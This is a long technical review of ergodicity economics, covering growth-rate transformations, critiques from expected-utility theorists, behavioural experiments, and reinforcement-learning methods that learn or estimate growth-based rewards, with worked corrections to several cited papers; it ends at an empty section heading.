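The square root, which the mathematician Gabriel Cramer proposed as a utility function in 1728, corresponds to dynamics between additive and multiplicative. If h = √W, then h′ = 1/(2√W), so the volatility must be 2β√W and the drift 2α√W + β². An agent with 100 times as much wealth faces shocks ten times as large, compared with shocks of the same size under additive dynamics and 100 times as large under multiplicative dynamics. Since √W grows by about α per unit of time, wealth grows roughly with the square of time. For every positive α, the average change in wealth therefore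 goes to infinity and the average change in log wealth goes to zero, so neither can rank two such processes. The average change in √W can, because it converges to α.

| Volatility b | Drift a that the condition requires | Transformation h | Long-run wealth if α is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | α | W | about αt |
| 2β√W | 2α√W + β² | √W | about (αt)² |
| βW | (α + ½β²)W | log W | about e^(αt) |
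| βe^(−W) | αe^(−W) − ½β²e^(−2W) | e^W | about log(αt) |

Peters and Adamou chose the example in the last row for its strangeness. Shocks shrink as wealth grows, so a rich agent tends to stay rich and a poor one has good reason to gamble. Economists would call someone who maximises the expected value of e^W risk-seeking, but Peters and Adamou point out that this behaviour is growth-optimal under these dynamics.

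### Most dynamics have no such transformation

For a given volatility function, the condition leaves only the ratio α/β free, so the permitted drifts form a one-parameter family. No ergodicity transformation exists for any other drift. If shocks have a constant size, for example, the drift must also be constant. With shocks like these, there is no ergodicity transformation for a savings account that earns interest but is subject to bills of random, fixed-scale size, or for any quantity that tends to return to a normal level.

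The condition fails if an investor with proportional gains and losses also earns a fixed wage c. Wealth then has a = c + μW and b = σW, but the condition requires a drift proportional to wealth, which holds only when c is zero. The logarithm is still useful. If the investments would grow without the wage, the wage eventually becomes negligible next to them, and log wealth grows at μ − ½σ² in the long run. The condition is therefore sufficient for a growth-optimal objective but not necessary. It determines whether some function turns wealth into Brownian motion with constant drift, and comparing long-run growth does not require such a function.

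The options that an agent compares must also share one transformation. The coin toss options do, because changing F rescales the volatility without changing its shape. But a job with additive income and an investment with multiplicative returns need different transformations. The job's growth rate is in dollars a year and the investment's is in per cent a year, so comparing the two numbers is meaningless. The original criterion can still rank the two options, because exponential growth eventually overtakes linear growth.

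Peters and Adamou also work backwards from utility functions to dynamics. They state that any invertible utility function with a twice-differentiable inverse has matching dynamics, under which maximising the expected change in utility is growth-optimal. This needs a qualification, because Brownian motion can reach any real number, while many utility functions take only a limited range of values. Suppose √W follows Brownian motion from a starting value of 10, with drift α = 0.1 and volatility β = 1. It hits zero in about 13.5% of runs. If an agent with no wealth cannot continue, √W grows at 0.1 in some runs and stops in others, so its growth rate is not ergodic.

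The problem is worse for power utility functions that are more risk-averse than the logarithm, such as −1/W. These have an upper limit, which corresponds to infinite wealth, and Brownian motion with positive drift is certain to reach it in finite time. Peters and Adamou acknowledge the bounds and suggest boundary conditions, such as keeping only the paths that stay inside them. But discarding the other paths changes the statistics of those that remain, so h no longer has a constant drift. The logarithm avoids the problem because it ranges over all real numbers, as does the linear function if wealth can be negative.

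### Expected utility theory does not assume ergodicity

*The ergodicity problem in economics* (Peters, 2019) presented the approach as a correction to economics as a whole. Peters wrote that expected utility theory and its descendants make "an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity". He argued that an expected value matters to an individual only if people pool their resources or if that value matches the time average.

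Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory makes no assumption about time. It ranks probability distributions over outcomes and applies to a decision one person makes once. Nobody has to receive the expected utility, just as nobody has to receive the average of a lottery's prizes. The classic justifications by Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Savage show that if a person's preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions, some utility function exists whose expected value reproduces those preferences. These justifications do not appeal to averages over people or over time.

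Doctor and colleagues are right that the growth-rate theory is the one that needs ergodicity, to equate an expected change with a time average. However, the consistency conditions do not determine which utility function to use, so they don't support maximising expected money in particular. Peters's coin toss is a good argument against doing that, and most economists would not do it for large stakes anyway.

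The coin toss contradicts Peters and Adamou's stronger claim that an agent who maximises expected utility is guaranteed to lose utility over time unless its utility function is the ergodicity transformation. An agent with utility −1/W is more cautious than a log bettor and stakes about 12.5% of its wealth each round. Its wealth, and therefore its utility, rises in almost every long run, though more slowly than at the Kelly fraction. Among agents with power utility, only those less cautious than Samuelson's square-root bettor, who stakes 50%, are sure to lose.

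### The growth rate as a norm

In *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, Toda (2023) compares ergodicity economics with expected-utility theory on a standard investment problem. An investor continuously rebalances between a safe asset with return r and a risky one that follows geometric Brownian motion with drift μ and volatility σ. To maximise growth, the investor should hold a share (μ − r)/σ² of wealth in the risky asset. An investor who maximises expected utility, with utility W^(1−η)/(1−η), should hold (μ − r)/(ησ²), where η measures risk aversion and η = 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility. If the risky asset returns four percentage points more than the safe one, with a volatility of 20%, maximising growth means putting all wealth into the risky asset, while an expected-utility maximiser with η = 4 should put in a quarter.

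Toda, an economist, argues that the growth-rate theory is pseudoscience because it yields few testable implications, though he accepts that this investment rule is one. The rule makes a sharper prediction than expected utility theory because its share depends only on market data, whereas expected utility theory's share also depends on η, which can vary from person to person. Some of Toda's other evidence, such as how few of Peters's papers appeared in economics journals, has little bearing on whether the theory is correct.

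His argument about spending is more persuasive. In his example, a person lives through youth, middle age and retirement, and decides in each period how much of their income to spend and how to invest the rest. Given a utility function, the expected incomes and the returns, economists can calculate a plan and compare it with what people do. Maximising growth gives no sensible plan. Money spent no longer grows, so maximising growth would mean spending as little as possible, and three periods are too few to count as a long run. Doctor and colleagues similarly object that people want to avoid temporary falls in income and to spend more while raising children, and that no single growth factor captures these preferences.

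Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimisation with "a new metaphysical justification". They argue that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave out psychology. The derivation with Itô's rule takes the aim of maximum growth as given, as do Kelly's and Breiman's results, so it doesn't refute their argument.

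Peters and Adamou argue on evolutionary grounds that agents that maximise growth accumulate more resources than others and come to dominate their environment. That may explain why such agents are common, but it does not give an individual agent a reason to maximise growth.

### Experiments with people

As a description of behaviour, the theory predicts that if the dynamics change, the same person will act as though their utility function had changed. In the usual form of expected utility theory, the function is a fixed property of the person.

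Meder, Hulme and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2021. Doctor and colleagues describe the design, working from an early version of the study. Each participant completed an additive and a multiplicative treatment, starting each with about 1,000 Danish kroner (about $150). In each treatment they made 312 choices between two gambles, each with two equally likely outcomes. The outcomes added or subtracted fixed sums in the additive treatment and multiplied wealth by a factor in the multiplicative one. At the end, the experimenters drew ten of the 312 rounds at random, applied their results and paid out the final sum.

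Lawson (2022) reports in *Expected Growth Criterion* that the participants' choices implied a roughly logarithmic utility function under multiplicative dynamics and a linear one under additive dynamics. Growth optimality predicts this shift. Peters and Adamou cite the experiment and a later one by Vanhoyweghen and colleagues as evidence that dynamics strongly influence preferences.

Doctor and colleagues dispute the interpretation. The analysis treated each choice as if its result were a final payment, although participants received only the sum at the end of the treatment. A proper test of expected utility theory would apply the theory to that sum. The experimenters also replaced sequences that ended below zero or above 4,000 kroner, so neither treatment was purely additive or multiplicative. And the analysis ignored the possibility that people treat a 50% chance as if it were larger or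 smaller. This omission could distort both estimated utility functions, but it does not by itself explain why they differ.

They propose another explanation for the difference. People find compounding hard to judge, so the consequences of a choice are less clear in the multiplicative treatment. Many people avoid gambles with unclear odds or complicated calculations, which would make them look more risk-averse in that treatment even if their utility function stayed the same.

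Growth optimality and aversion to unclear odds both predict more caution under multiplicative dynamics, so the direction of the shift can't distinguish them. The size of the shift is more informative, because growth optimality predicts that η rises from exactly 0 to exactly 1. A third treatment with square-root dynamics would be a harder test, because growth optimality predicts η = ½ there, while aversion to unclear odds predicts no particular value. Peters and Adamou suggest that experimenters could use their wider family of dynamics for such tests.

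A positive result would not show that people choose this way because it earns them more in the experiment. Over ten rounds of the coin toss, a 25% stake raises log wealth by 0.06 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.35. In an experiment with similar gambles, luck would affect final wealth far more than choosing the growth-optimal stake would. People might instead be following a habit that serves them well over longer periods.

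### Short horizons

Doctor and colleagues give an example in which maximising the growth rate leads to an absurd choice. A person with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, so the person certainly ends with a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999 and by 10^(−200,000) otherwise, which gives a 99.97% chance of ending with $10 million. Yet A has the higher growth rate, because the base-10 logarithm of wealth falls by 3 per round under A and by about 19 on average under B, where the rare loss is so extreme.

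Almost everyone would choose B for three rounds, but A wins over a long enough horizon. After about 6,900 rounds, the disaster in B is more likely than not to have happened, and one disaster is enough to put A ahead at that point. The example therefore shows that the growth rate is a poor criterion for three rounds, but not that it is wrong for the long run. The example also counts against logarithmic utility, which ranks A above B at every horizon. Expected utility theory can accommodate the choice of B only because it allows other utility functions.

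Peters and Gell-Mann had already excluded one-shot gambles, which they call "ill-conceived" because nearly every gamble affects what a person can do afterwards. They say their methods give little insight into such gambles, and their example of a true one is a coin toss after which the player drops dead. But many decisions fall between a single toss and an endless sequence, and the theory does not specify how many rounds are enough for it to apply.

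The drift α and volatility β of h give a rough estimate of how long growth takes to match the effect of luck. After a time t, growth has added αt to h, while luck has typically moved it by β√t. The two are equal at t = (β/α)². For the Kelly bettor in the coin toss, this is about 320 rounds, and after 100 rounds the bettor is still below the starting wealth in 31% of runs. For the investor who puts everything into the risky asset with a four-point advantage and 20% volatility, growth is only two percentage points a year higher than in the safe asset, so the expected lead takes 100 years to equal one standard deviation.

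Lawson, who supports the programme, also notes that life is too short for the limit to apply. One of his axioms for growth-rate preferences conflicts with ranking processes by their long-run growth rate. It requires that if someone prefers process X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z must be worse than Y. Suppose X, Y and Z are accounts that grow at 5%, 3% and 1% a year. If even 1% of the money starts in X and the rest in Z, the mixture eventually grows at 5% and ranks above Y, so no mixture is worse than Y. With continuous compounding, this mixture takes 230 years to overtake Y, a delay that the long-run growth rate does not reflect.

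Ford and Kay have also debated uncertainty over a finite horizon with the programme's supporters. In *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”*, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) interpret the critics as saying that the theory works only where no measurable uncertainty remains. They answer that uncertainty is large where the model operates, and that this is why its predictions in experiments differ from those of expected utility theory. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, Ford and Kay (2024) say that the reply misread them and left their criticism unanswered.

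As in the dispute with Samuelson, the effect of luck on the growth rate fades over a long horizon, but its effect on final wealth does not. For a 25% stake in the coin toss, one standard deviation of luck changes final wealth by a factor of about 34 after 1,000 rounds and about 2 × 10^15 after 100,000.

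## Learning the transformation from data

Peters and Adamou's method needs formulas for drift and volatility, but a learning agent usually has only the rewards it has observed. In *Non-Ergodicity in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Baumann, Noorani and colleagues proposed estimating the transformation h from those rewards. This paper is an earlier version of the source of the PPO tests described above. The final version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

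Their method adapts the variance-stabilising transformation, which the statistician Maurice Bartlett described in 1947 for data whose spread depends on their level. If the variance at level u is v(u), the transformation is

h(x) = ∫ du / √v(u), integrated up to x.

The transformation h stretches the scale where the spread is small and compresses it where the spread is large, so the transformed data have roughly the same variance everywhere. For example, the variance of a count, such as the number of accidents in a week, often equals its mean, in which case h is proportional to the square root of the count.

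Baumann and colleagues let v(u) be the variance of the next change in wealth when wealth is u. The formula then matches the condition on shocks in the derivation with Itô's rule, where h′ is inversely proportional to the volatility, except that here the volatility comes from data.

### From a recorded run to h

The method has four steps:

1. Run the agent and record its wealth W after every step.
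2. Take the logarithm of each squared change in wealth and plot it against the wealth before the change. Fit a smooth curve with LOESS, a method that fits a simple function around each point and gives nearby data more weight.
3. Exponentiate the curve to estimate the average squared change at each level of wealth, then integrate one over its square root to get h.
4. Train the agent with the change in h as its reward.

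Baumann and colleagues use the average squared change because using the variance would also require estimating how the average change depends on wealth. They fit the curve to logarithms so that the estimate is always positive and has a square root.

In the coin toss with everything staked, heads changes wealth by 0.5W and tails by −0.4W. The squared changes are 0.25W² and 0.16W², with an average of 0.205W². Therefore

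h(W) = ∫ dW / (√0.205 × W) ≈ 2.21 log W + constant.

The constant cancels when the agent receives changes in h, and the factor 2.21 does not affect which stake is best. Any other fixed stake F gives squared changes of 0.205F²W² on average, which alters only the factor. In principle, a single run at F = 1 is therefore enough to find the right transformation for every stake. The integral must start from positive wealth because the logarithm goes to minus infinity at zero.

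One run covers only part of the range of wealth. In a 1,000-round run with everything staked, wealth typically falls from 100 to below 1 after about 90 rounds, so most of the data come from very low wealth. Such a run has only a 6–7% chance of ever reaching 17,517, the median final wealth of the agent trained on the learned h. If the recorded run was typical, that agent spent much of its test at wealth levels where h was extrapolated.

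### The coin-toss results

Baumann and colleagues recorded a run at F = 1, fitted h and trained PPO on the changes in h. They tested this policy like the two earlier ones, with 100 runs of 1,000 rounds from a starting wealth of 100. The last row of the table gives calculated values for a constant stake at the Kelly fraction.

| Reward used in training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
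| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in the learned h | 17,517 | 956,884 |
| None (constant stake of 25%) | about 49,800 | about 24.8 million |

The learned transformation turned a policy that typically loses almost everything into one that typically multiplies wealth by 175. A constant stake of either 15% or 35% would produce about the same median wealth.

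In this game an accurate h is proportional to the logarithm, so both rewards have the same best policy, and the higher median does not show that the learned function is better than the logarithm. The difference in medians is too large to come from luck in the 100 test runs alone, but each row describes a single trained policy, and Baumann and colleagues note that the numbers vary between training runs. Errors in the fitted curve or the different scale of the rewards could also have contributed.

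The means are much less informative than the medians. About half of the expected 24.8 million in the last row comes from runs with at least 556 heads in 1,000 tosses. Only about one run in 4,500 has that many, so a test of 100 runs has about a 2% chance of including one. The sample mean is therefore usually far below the expected value, though an occasional lucky run can push it far above.

The raw-reward policy can't have staked a constant 69%, the stake that matches its median, because its mean over a million runs, about 48,010, is too low. With that stake, about 360 of the runs would each end with more than 48 billion, and any one of them would lift the mean above 48,010. The policy may have staked less when its wealth was high.

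Baumann's blog post *An ergodicity perspective on reinforcement learning* describes similar tests with less training. He trained PPO for 10,000 episodes of 100 tosses each and ran each learned policy ten times. The policy trained on raw rewards was behind in nine of the ten runs after 100 tosses, and in all ten when he extended the test to 1,000. The policy trained on the change in log wealth was ahead in all ten runs of both tests. Its result after 100 tosses involves some luck, since even an agent with a tiny stake is behind at that point about 14% of the time and has only a 23% chance of being ahead in all ten runs.

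Baumann argues that more training on raw rewards would make matters worse, because it would include more of the rare lucky episodes. He did get a winning policy from raw rewards by limiting training to 1,000 episodes of 10,000 tosses each. But he points out that there is no obvious way to choose these numbers in advance for a problem that nobody can solve analytically.

### Constant variance does not ensure constant drift

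A variance-stabilising transformation addresses only the variance of the changes, not their mean, and for most dynamics no function makes both constant.

Suppose the savings account with random bills earns 1% interest per step and also has random shocks with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10. The variance of the changes is the same at every level of wealth, so the variance-stabilising transformation is linear. But the average change grows with wealth, from 1 at a wealth of 100 to 100 at a wealth of 10,000.

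Using squared changes instead of the variance gives a different h, which still isn't ergodic. The average squared change is 100 + 1 = 101 at a wealth of 100 and 100 + 10,000 = 10,100 at a wealth of 10,000. Dividing by the square root gives these changes in h:

| Wealth | Average change in h | Standard deviation of the change in h |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The average squared change in h is now constant, but the mean and variance of the change vary with wealth. At low wealth the changes come almost entirely from luck, and at high wealth almost entirely from interest. This h may still be a reasonable objective, since it approaches a multiple of the logarithm as wealth grows, but the argument that its expected change equals its time-average change no longer applies.

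Baumann and colleagues prove that the average squared change is approximately proportional to the variance, assuming that some h already makes the changes independent of wealth. The proof therefore cannot justify the method where no such function exists. A user could check for this problem by plotting the changes in the fitted h against wealth. If the average change varies with wealth, the fitted h is not an ergodicity transformation.

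Fitting the curve to logarithms introduces another error. Baumann and colleagues treat the fitted curve as the logarithm of the average squared change, but it estimates the average logarithm of the squared change, which is lower. The error is harmless in the coin toss because the fit gives 0.2W² instead of 0.205W², so h is still proportional to log W.

The error can be serious when large changes are rare. Suppose wealth changes by 1 on 99 of every 100 steps and by 100 on the remaining step, with gains and losses equally likely. The average squared change is about 101, or a typical change of about 10. Averaging the logarithms of the squared changes and then exponentiating gives about 1.1, or a typical change of about 1.05. If the rare shocks occur only at high wealth, h should be about ten times flatter there than at low wealth, but the method leaves its slope almost unchanged. The method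 is therefore least accurate for rare, large losses, which are a common reason to want a different objective.

Steps with no reward are a problem too, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Many tasks give no reward until the agent reaches a goal. Adding a small constant to every squared change would avoid the infinity, but h would then depend on the constant.

The 2026 tutorial by Baumann and colleagues summarises the method as fitting the LOESS curve and then interpolating a function h. Read literally, this uses the fitted curve itself as the transformation and omits the exponential, the square root and the integral. An implementation with this mistake would still pass the coin-toss test, because the fitted curve there is 2 log W plus a constant. Under square-root dynamics it would give log W instead of √W. Under additive dynamics the curve would be flat, and the agent would receive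 a reward of zero whatever it did. Baumann and colleagues have released a Python implementation, and an additive game would be a better test of such code than the coin toss.

### Cart-pole and reacher

To see whether the method works beyond betting games, Baumann and colleagues tried it on two standard control tasks. In cart-pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and receives a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls. In reacher, the agent moves a jointed arm so that the tip tracks a target point.

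The researchers used REINFORCE, an algorithm that plays a whole episode and then makes actions that led to high returns more likely. The standard version learned from the ordinary returns. In the "ergodic" version, they derived h from the returns of each recorded run, applied it to those returns, and used the transformed returns for the update. The table gives the design.

| | Cart-pole | Reacher |
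|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | 1,000 | 500 |
| Steps per training episode | 100 | 200 |
| Test episodes | 100 | 100 |
| Steps per test episode | 200 | 200 |
| Other change in testing | Length of the pole | Length and mass of the links |

In cart-pole, the ergodic version came close to the maximum return of 200 in testing. Baumann and colleagues say in the text that standard REINFORCE performed "significantly worse", but they call the improvement slight in the caption to the same results. The difference was clearer in reacher. Both versions improved during training, but when the arm changed, the standard version's return fell close to the minimum while the ergodic version still performed well.

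The cart-pole result is surprising because the transformation should have had no effect. Every change in the return is 1, so the logarithm of its square is 0 and the fitted curve is flat. The transformation is then h(W) = W, which makes the two versions of REINFORCE the same algorithm. The risk in cart-pole is that the pole falls and the rewards stop, which shortens the run but doesn't change the size of the rewards used to estimate h.

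Discounting is a possible explanation. Both versions used a discount rate of 0.99, which means that each step counts for 1% less than the one before. Suppose the algorithm applies the discount before the transformation. After k steps the discounted return is

W = 100 × (1 − 0.99^k),

and the next discounted reward is 0.99^k, which equals 1 − W/100. Integrating one over this quantity gives

h(W) = −100 log(1 − W/100) ≈ 1.005k.

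The transformed return is proportional to the number of steps, so the transformation exactly undoes the discount. In standard REINFORCE, the hundredth step counts only 37% as much as the first. Without the discount, all steps count equally, which gives the agent more reason to avoid falling late in an episode. This could help when the test lasts twice as long. If this is the cause, standard REINFORCE without a discount should do just as well.

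The paper does not include that comparison or any other test that would isolate the cause. Chance differences between training runs could also explain a slight improvement. Baumann and colleagues suggest that optimising growth rates might make the discount factor unnecessary, but they leave this for future work.

Refitting h after every run creates another problem because the agent's behaviour then affects the scale on which it is scored. In the coin toss, a run with stake F gives h ≈ 2.21 log W / F. The agent's average reward per round is then proportional to its growth rate divided by its stake, g(F)/F. This reward is about 0.055 at a stake of 25% and 0.11 at 1%, and it keeps rising slightly as the stake approaches zero, so an agent trained this way would learn to bet almost nothing. Baumann and colleagues avoided the problem in the coin toss by fitting h once, at F = 1, and keeping it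 fixed.

Something similar could happen with a robot arm. Suppose the reward at each step is minus the distance to the target and starts at −1. One policy reduces the distance by 10% per step and another by 20%. Their raw returns approach −10 and −5 respectively, so the faster policy is better. If h is fitted separately and exactly to each run, the transformed rewards are about −1.05 per step for the slower policy and −1.12 for the faster one, which reverses the ranking.

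The ergodic version still did better in reacher, so the actual rewards or the smoothing of the curve must have preserved enough information to learn from. Having rewards of similar size throughout training may also have helped, because large rewards can dominate REINFORCE's noisy updates. Comparing the ergodic version with standard REINFORCE on rescaled rewards would separate this effect from any benefit of ergodicity.

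In an appendix, Baumann and colleagues also used their transformation to choose the learning rates and discount factor of other algorithms. They compared it with BOIL, a method that condenses a learning curve into one score and searches for the settings with the best score. Over five training runs, their transformation did about as well as BOIL's own scoring function in cart-pole and better in reacher. This suggests that the transformation can help summarise learning curves, but it is not evidence that the policies grow faster or avoid ruin.

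### Whole runs and missing states

Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a complete record of returns before it can estimate h. This works for REINFORCE, which updates only at the end of an episode, and for games like the coin toss, where one preliminary run reveals the dynamics. They have not yet found a way to use the method with algorithms that update after every step, such as ordinary Q-learning.

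They also acknowledge that h depends only on the accumulated return, not on the agent's state or action. Suppose a casino has one table with fixed stakes and another where players bet a share of their wealth. At any given wealth, the data mix squared changes from both tables, in proportions that depend on how often the agent visited each. The fitted h is then a compromise between a linear function and a logarithm, and it changes if the agent starts to prefer one table.

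A transformation that depends on the state could distinguish between the tables, and Baumann and colleagues propose this as a direction for research. Learning it would require data from every relevant state, including those the current policy rarely visits. They also suggest learning the transformation and the policy together, but expect this to be harder than learning them separately.

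## Adding a geometric-mean term to Q-learning

Learning a transformation from data requires a recorded run, so it doesn't work with algorithms that update during the run. Xinyi Sheng and Dominik Baumann tried to remove this restriction in *Beyond expected value* (IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, December 2025). Their algorithm estimates growth from a short window of rewards and adds the estimate to Q-learning, a standard method for learning the value of each action.

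### One-step and multi-step Q-learning

Q-learning keeps a table with an entry q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry estimates the discounted return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When a step yields a reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves the entry part of the way towards a target:

q(s, a) ← (1 − α) q(s, a) + α [r + γ max q(s′, a′)].

Here α is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′.

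The theory behind this update uses the Bellman operator, which replaces every entry in a table with the expected value of its target. If two tables differ by at most d in any entry, they differ by at most γd after the operator is applied to both. Because of this property, called contraction, applying the operator repeatedly makes any starting table converge to the same one, which contains the optimal values.

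The algorithm uses only sampled targets, but their errors average out. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards between 0 and 1 and a simulator that can sample every state and action. Ignoring logarithmic factors, updating each entry a number of times proportional to 1/((1 − γ)^4 ε²) is enough to bring them all within ε of their optimal values with high probability. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this number by 10,000.

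Multi-step Q-learning uses N rewards in each update instead of one. The target becomes

r_0 + γ r_1 + … + γ^(N−1) r_(N−1) + γ^N max q(s_N, a).

Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton (2019), in *Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that longer windows consistently improved performance in mountain car, a small control task. But they point out that when N is greater than 1, it is unclear which policy's values the algorithm estimates. The later actions in the window come from the agent's actual behaviour, including random exploration, rather than from the best policy. Training on stored data from older policies adds a bias for the same reason, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

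### A weighted sum of return and growth

Sheng and Baumann propose to maximise

(1 − λ) × E[r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …] + λ × G,

where G is the time-average growth rate and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. With λ = 0 this is the usual objective, and with λ = 1 only growth counts.

The two terms have different units, so the effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the rewards. In the coin toss with γ = 0.9 and a starting wealth of 100, staking everything gives an expected discounted return of about 90.9 and a growth rate of −0.053, while staking 25% gives 14.1 and +0.006. The 25% stake scores higher only if λ is above 0.9992. If the starting wealth is 1, the threshold falls to about 0.93, although the game is the same. With γ = 0.99, the expected discounted return is infinite for every stake above about 20%, so the objective ranks all those stakes equally for any λ below 1.

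To show that a growth rate exists, Sheng and Baumann assume that the accumulated return follows geometric Brownian motion whose drift μ_i and volatility σ_i depend on the current state i. If the agent's policy leads it to spend a long-run share d_i of its time in state i, the growth rate is

G = Σ d_i (μ_i − ½σ_i²).

The proof divides a long run into stretches spent in a single state. In each stretch, log wealth changes by (μ_i − ½σ_i²) per unit of time plus noise. The variance of the total noise grows in proportion to time, so the noise in the average rate shrinks to zero as the run gets longer.

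Suppose a calm state and a turbulent state both have a drift of 5%, but their volatilities are 10% and 45% respectively. The growth rate is then +4.5% in the calm state and −5.1% in the turbulent one. An agent that spends half its time in each shrinks by about 0.3% per unit of time, while one that spends three quarters of its time in the calm state grows by about 2.1%.

The paper then confuses the growth rate G with a growth factor. It sets the ratio of wealth from one step to the next equal to G, when the ratio should be e^G. At the Kelly fraction in the coin toss, the rate is 0.0062 and the factor is 1.0062, so under the paper's equation the agent would lose more than 99% of its wealth in the first round. The error does little harm in itself, because the factor ranks policies in the same order as the rate.

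### The contraction proof assumes that growth is known

For the theoretical analysis, Sheng and Baumann assume that G is known. Their operator multiplies each reward by 1 − λ and adds a bonus of (1 − γ)λG at every step, so that the discounted sum of the bonuses is λG.

They prove that the N-step version of this operator contracts by a factor of γ^N. When the operator is applied to two tables, the rewards and bonuses are the same for both, so they cancel when the results are subtracted. This leaves γ times the difference between the tables' best entries at the next state, which is at most γ times the largest difference between the tables. Repeating the argument N times gives γ^N. With γ = 0.99 and N = 5, each application removes at least 4.9% of the largest error.

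The proof does not cover the algorithm, because the algorithm has to estimate G. But even an agent that knew G could not use this operator to find the policy with the best growth. In the operator, G is the growth rate of the policy that maximises the combined objective. Sheng and Baumann also assume that every state can be reached from every other, so this rate does not depend on where the agent starts or what it does first. Every action therefore gets the same bonus, so the bonus can't change which action is best. For any λ below 1, the operator leads to the same policy as ordinary Q-learning, and at λ = 1 all actions tie.

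To illustrate the problem, suppose there is one state with two actions, γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.9. The risky action has an expected reward of 2 and a growth rate of −1, and the safe action has an expected reward of 1 and a growth rate of +1.

| Policy | Expected discounted return | Growth rate | Combined objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always risky | 20 | −1 | 1.1 |
| Always safe | 10 | +1 | 1.9 |

The safe policy is better, so G = 1 and the bonus is 0.09 per step for both actions. The operator then assigns the risky action 0.1 × 2 + 0.09 = 0.29 per step and the safe one 0.19, so it selects the risky action. Its fixed point is 2.9, which no policy can achieve. Sheng and Baumann state that the fixed point is the highest attainable value of the combined objective, but for λ below 1 this is true only if the policy that achieves that value also has the highest expected return.

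The practical algorithm avoids this problem because it replaces the constant G with an estimate Ĝ that depends on what happened in the window. Its target is

(1 − λ) × (discounted sum of N rewards) + λ(1 − γ^N)Ĝ + γ^N max q(s_N, a).

Anything the agent learns about growth therefore comes from the estimate. The printed algorithm also omits the factor γ^N before the last term, though the paper's formula for multi-step Q-learning includes it. Implementations need this factor because without it the values can grow without limit when rewards are positive.

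### The signed root is not a geometric mean

A geometric mean of N growth factors is the N-th root of their product, which equals (W_N/W_0)^(1/N). Sheng and Baumann wanted an estimator that also works when returns are negative. Roots of negative numbers cause trouble, and the ratio of two negative returns is positive, which could hide a decline. They therefore use

Ĝ = sgn(S) × |S|^(1/N),

where S is the sum of N successive rewards and sgn(S) is its sign. They call this a modified geometric mean, but it takes the root of a difference in wealth, not of a ratio. The table compares the two for an agent that starts with 100 and stakes everything on two coin tosses.

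| Tosses | Final wealth | Geometric mean of growth factors | Signed root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 225 | 1.50 | 11.2 |
| One of each | 90 | 0.95 | −3.2 |
| Two tails | 36 | 0.60 | −8.0 |

Starting with a wealth of 10,000 would leave the geometric means unchanged but make the signed roots ten times as large. More data doesn't remove this error. At the Kelly fraction, the average signed root over infinitely many two-round windows is about 0.76 from a wealth of 100 and 7.6 from a wealth of 10,000, although the growth factor is 1.0062 in both cases.

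The signed root also changes the agent's attitude to risk. For N greater than 1, it is concave for gains, so an agent that maximises the average signed root prefers a certain gain to a gamble with the same mean. It is convex for losses, so the agent prefers a gamble to a certain loss with the same mean. With N = 2, for example, a certain loss of 4 scores −2, while an even chance of losing 0 or 8 scores an average of −√8/2, or about −1.41.

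The agent may even accept a much worse average to avoid a small certain loss. A 10% chance of losing 100 scores −1, which is better than the −2 for a certain loss of 4, even though its average loss is 10. This is a serious drawback in a method meant to protect individual runs, because it compresses the largest losses most.

Other researchers had already used a signed square root in Q-learning for a different purpose. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, wanted to stabilise training on Atari games whose scores differ greatly in size. They compress the values with the function

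h(x) = sgn(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.01x,

but they undo the compression before adding the next reward and then apply it again. They prove that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged in deterministic problems. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) still uses this function, with a smaller linear term.

Sheng and Baumann never undo the root, so it can change which policy is best even when nothing is random. Suppose one policy earns 4 in each of two windows and another earns 9 in one and nothing in the other. With N = 2 and no discounting, the signed roots sum to 4 for the first policy and 3 for the second, although the second earns more in total.

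### The window length sets the stake

In the coin toss, N determines how much risk the estimator favours. The table gives the constant stake that maximises the average signed root over one window, and the growth rate at that stake. The starting wealth does not affect these stakes because it scales every outcome in the window equally.

| Window length N | Stake with the highest average signed root | Growth rate per round |
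|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | −5.3% |
| 2 | about 32% | +0.57% |
| 5 | about 17.5% | +0.57% |
| 100 | just under 5% | +0.2% |
| Tending to infinity | 25% | +0.62% |

With N = 1, the signed root is the reward itself, so the agent stakes everything. With N = 100, the size of the gain or loss hardly matters, because the hundredth root of most numbers is close to 1. The score then depends mainly on how often the agent finishes a window ahead, which happens in about 86% of windows with a tiny stake but only 69% at the Kelly fraction. The estimator therefore gives tiny stakes a higher score.

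The signed root estimates growth well only over windows of many thousands of rounds. If wealth grows at rate g over such a window of N rounds, the gain is roughly W_0 e^(gN), and its N-th root is close to the true growth factor, e^g. If wealth shrinks, the loss approaches W_0 and the signed root approaches −1, regardless of the rate of decline.

In their 2026 tutorial, Baumann and colleagues applied the algorithm to the coin toss with λ = 1 and plotted individual runs of a winning policy. With N = 2 or N = 5, the signed root favours a stake that wins in the long run, so a winning policy is expected and does not show that the algorithm measures growth accurately.

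### Lunar Lander and cart-pole

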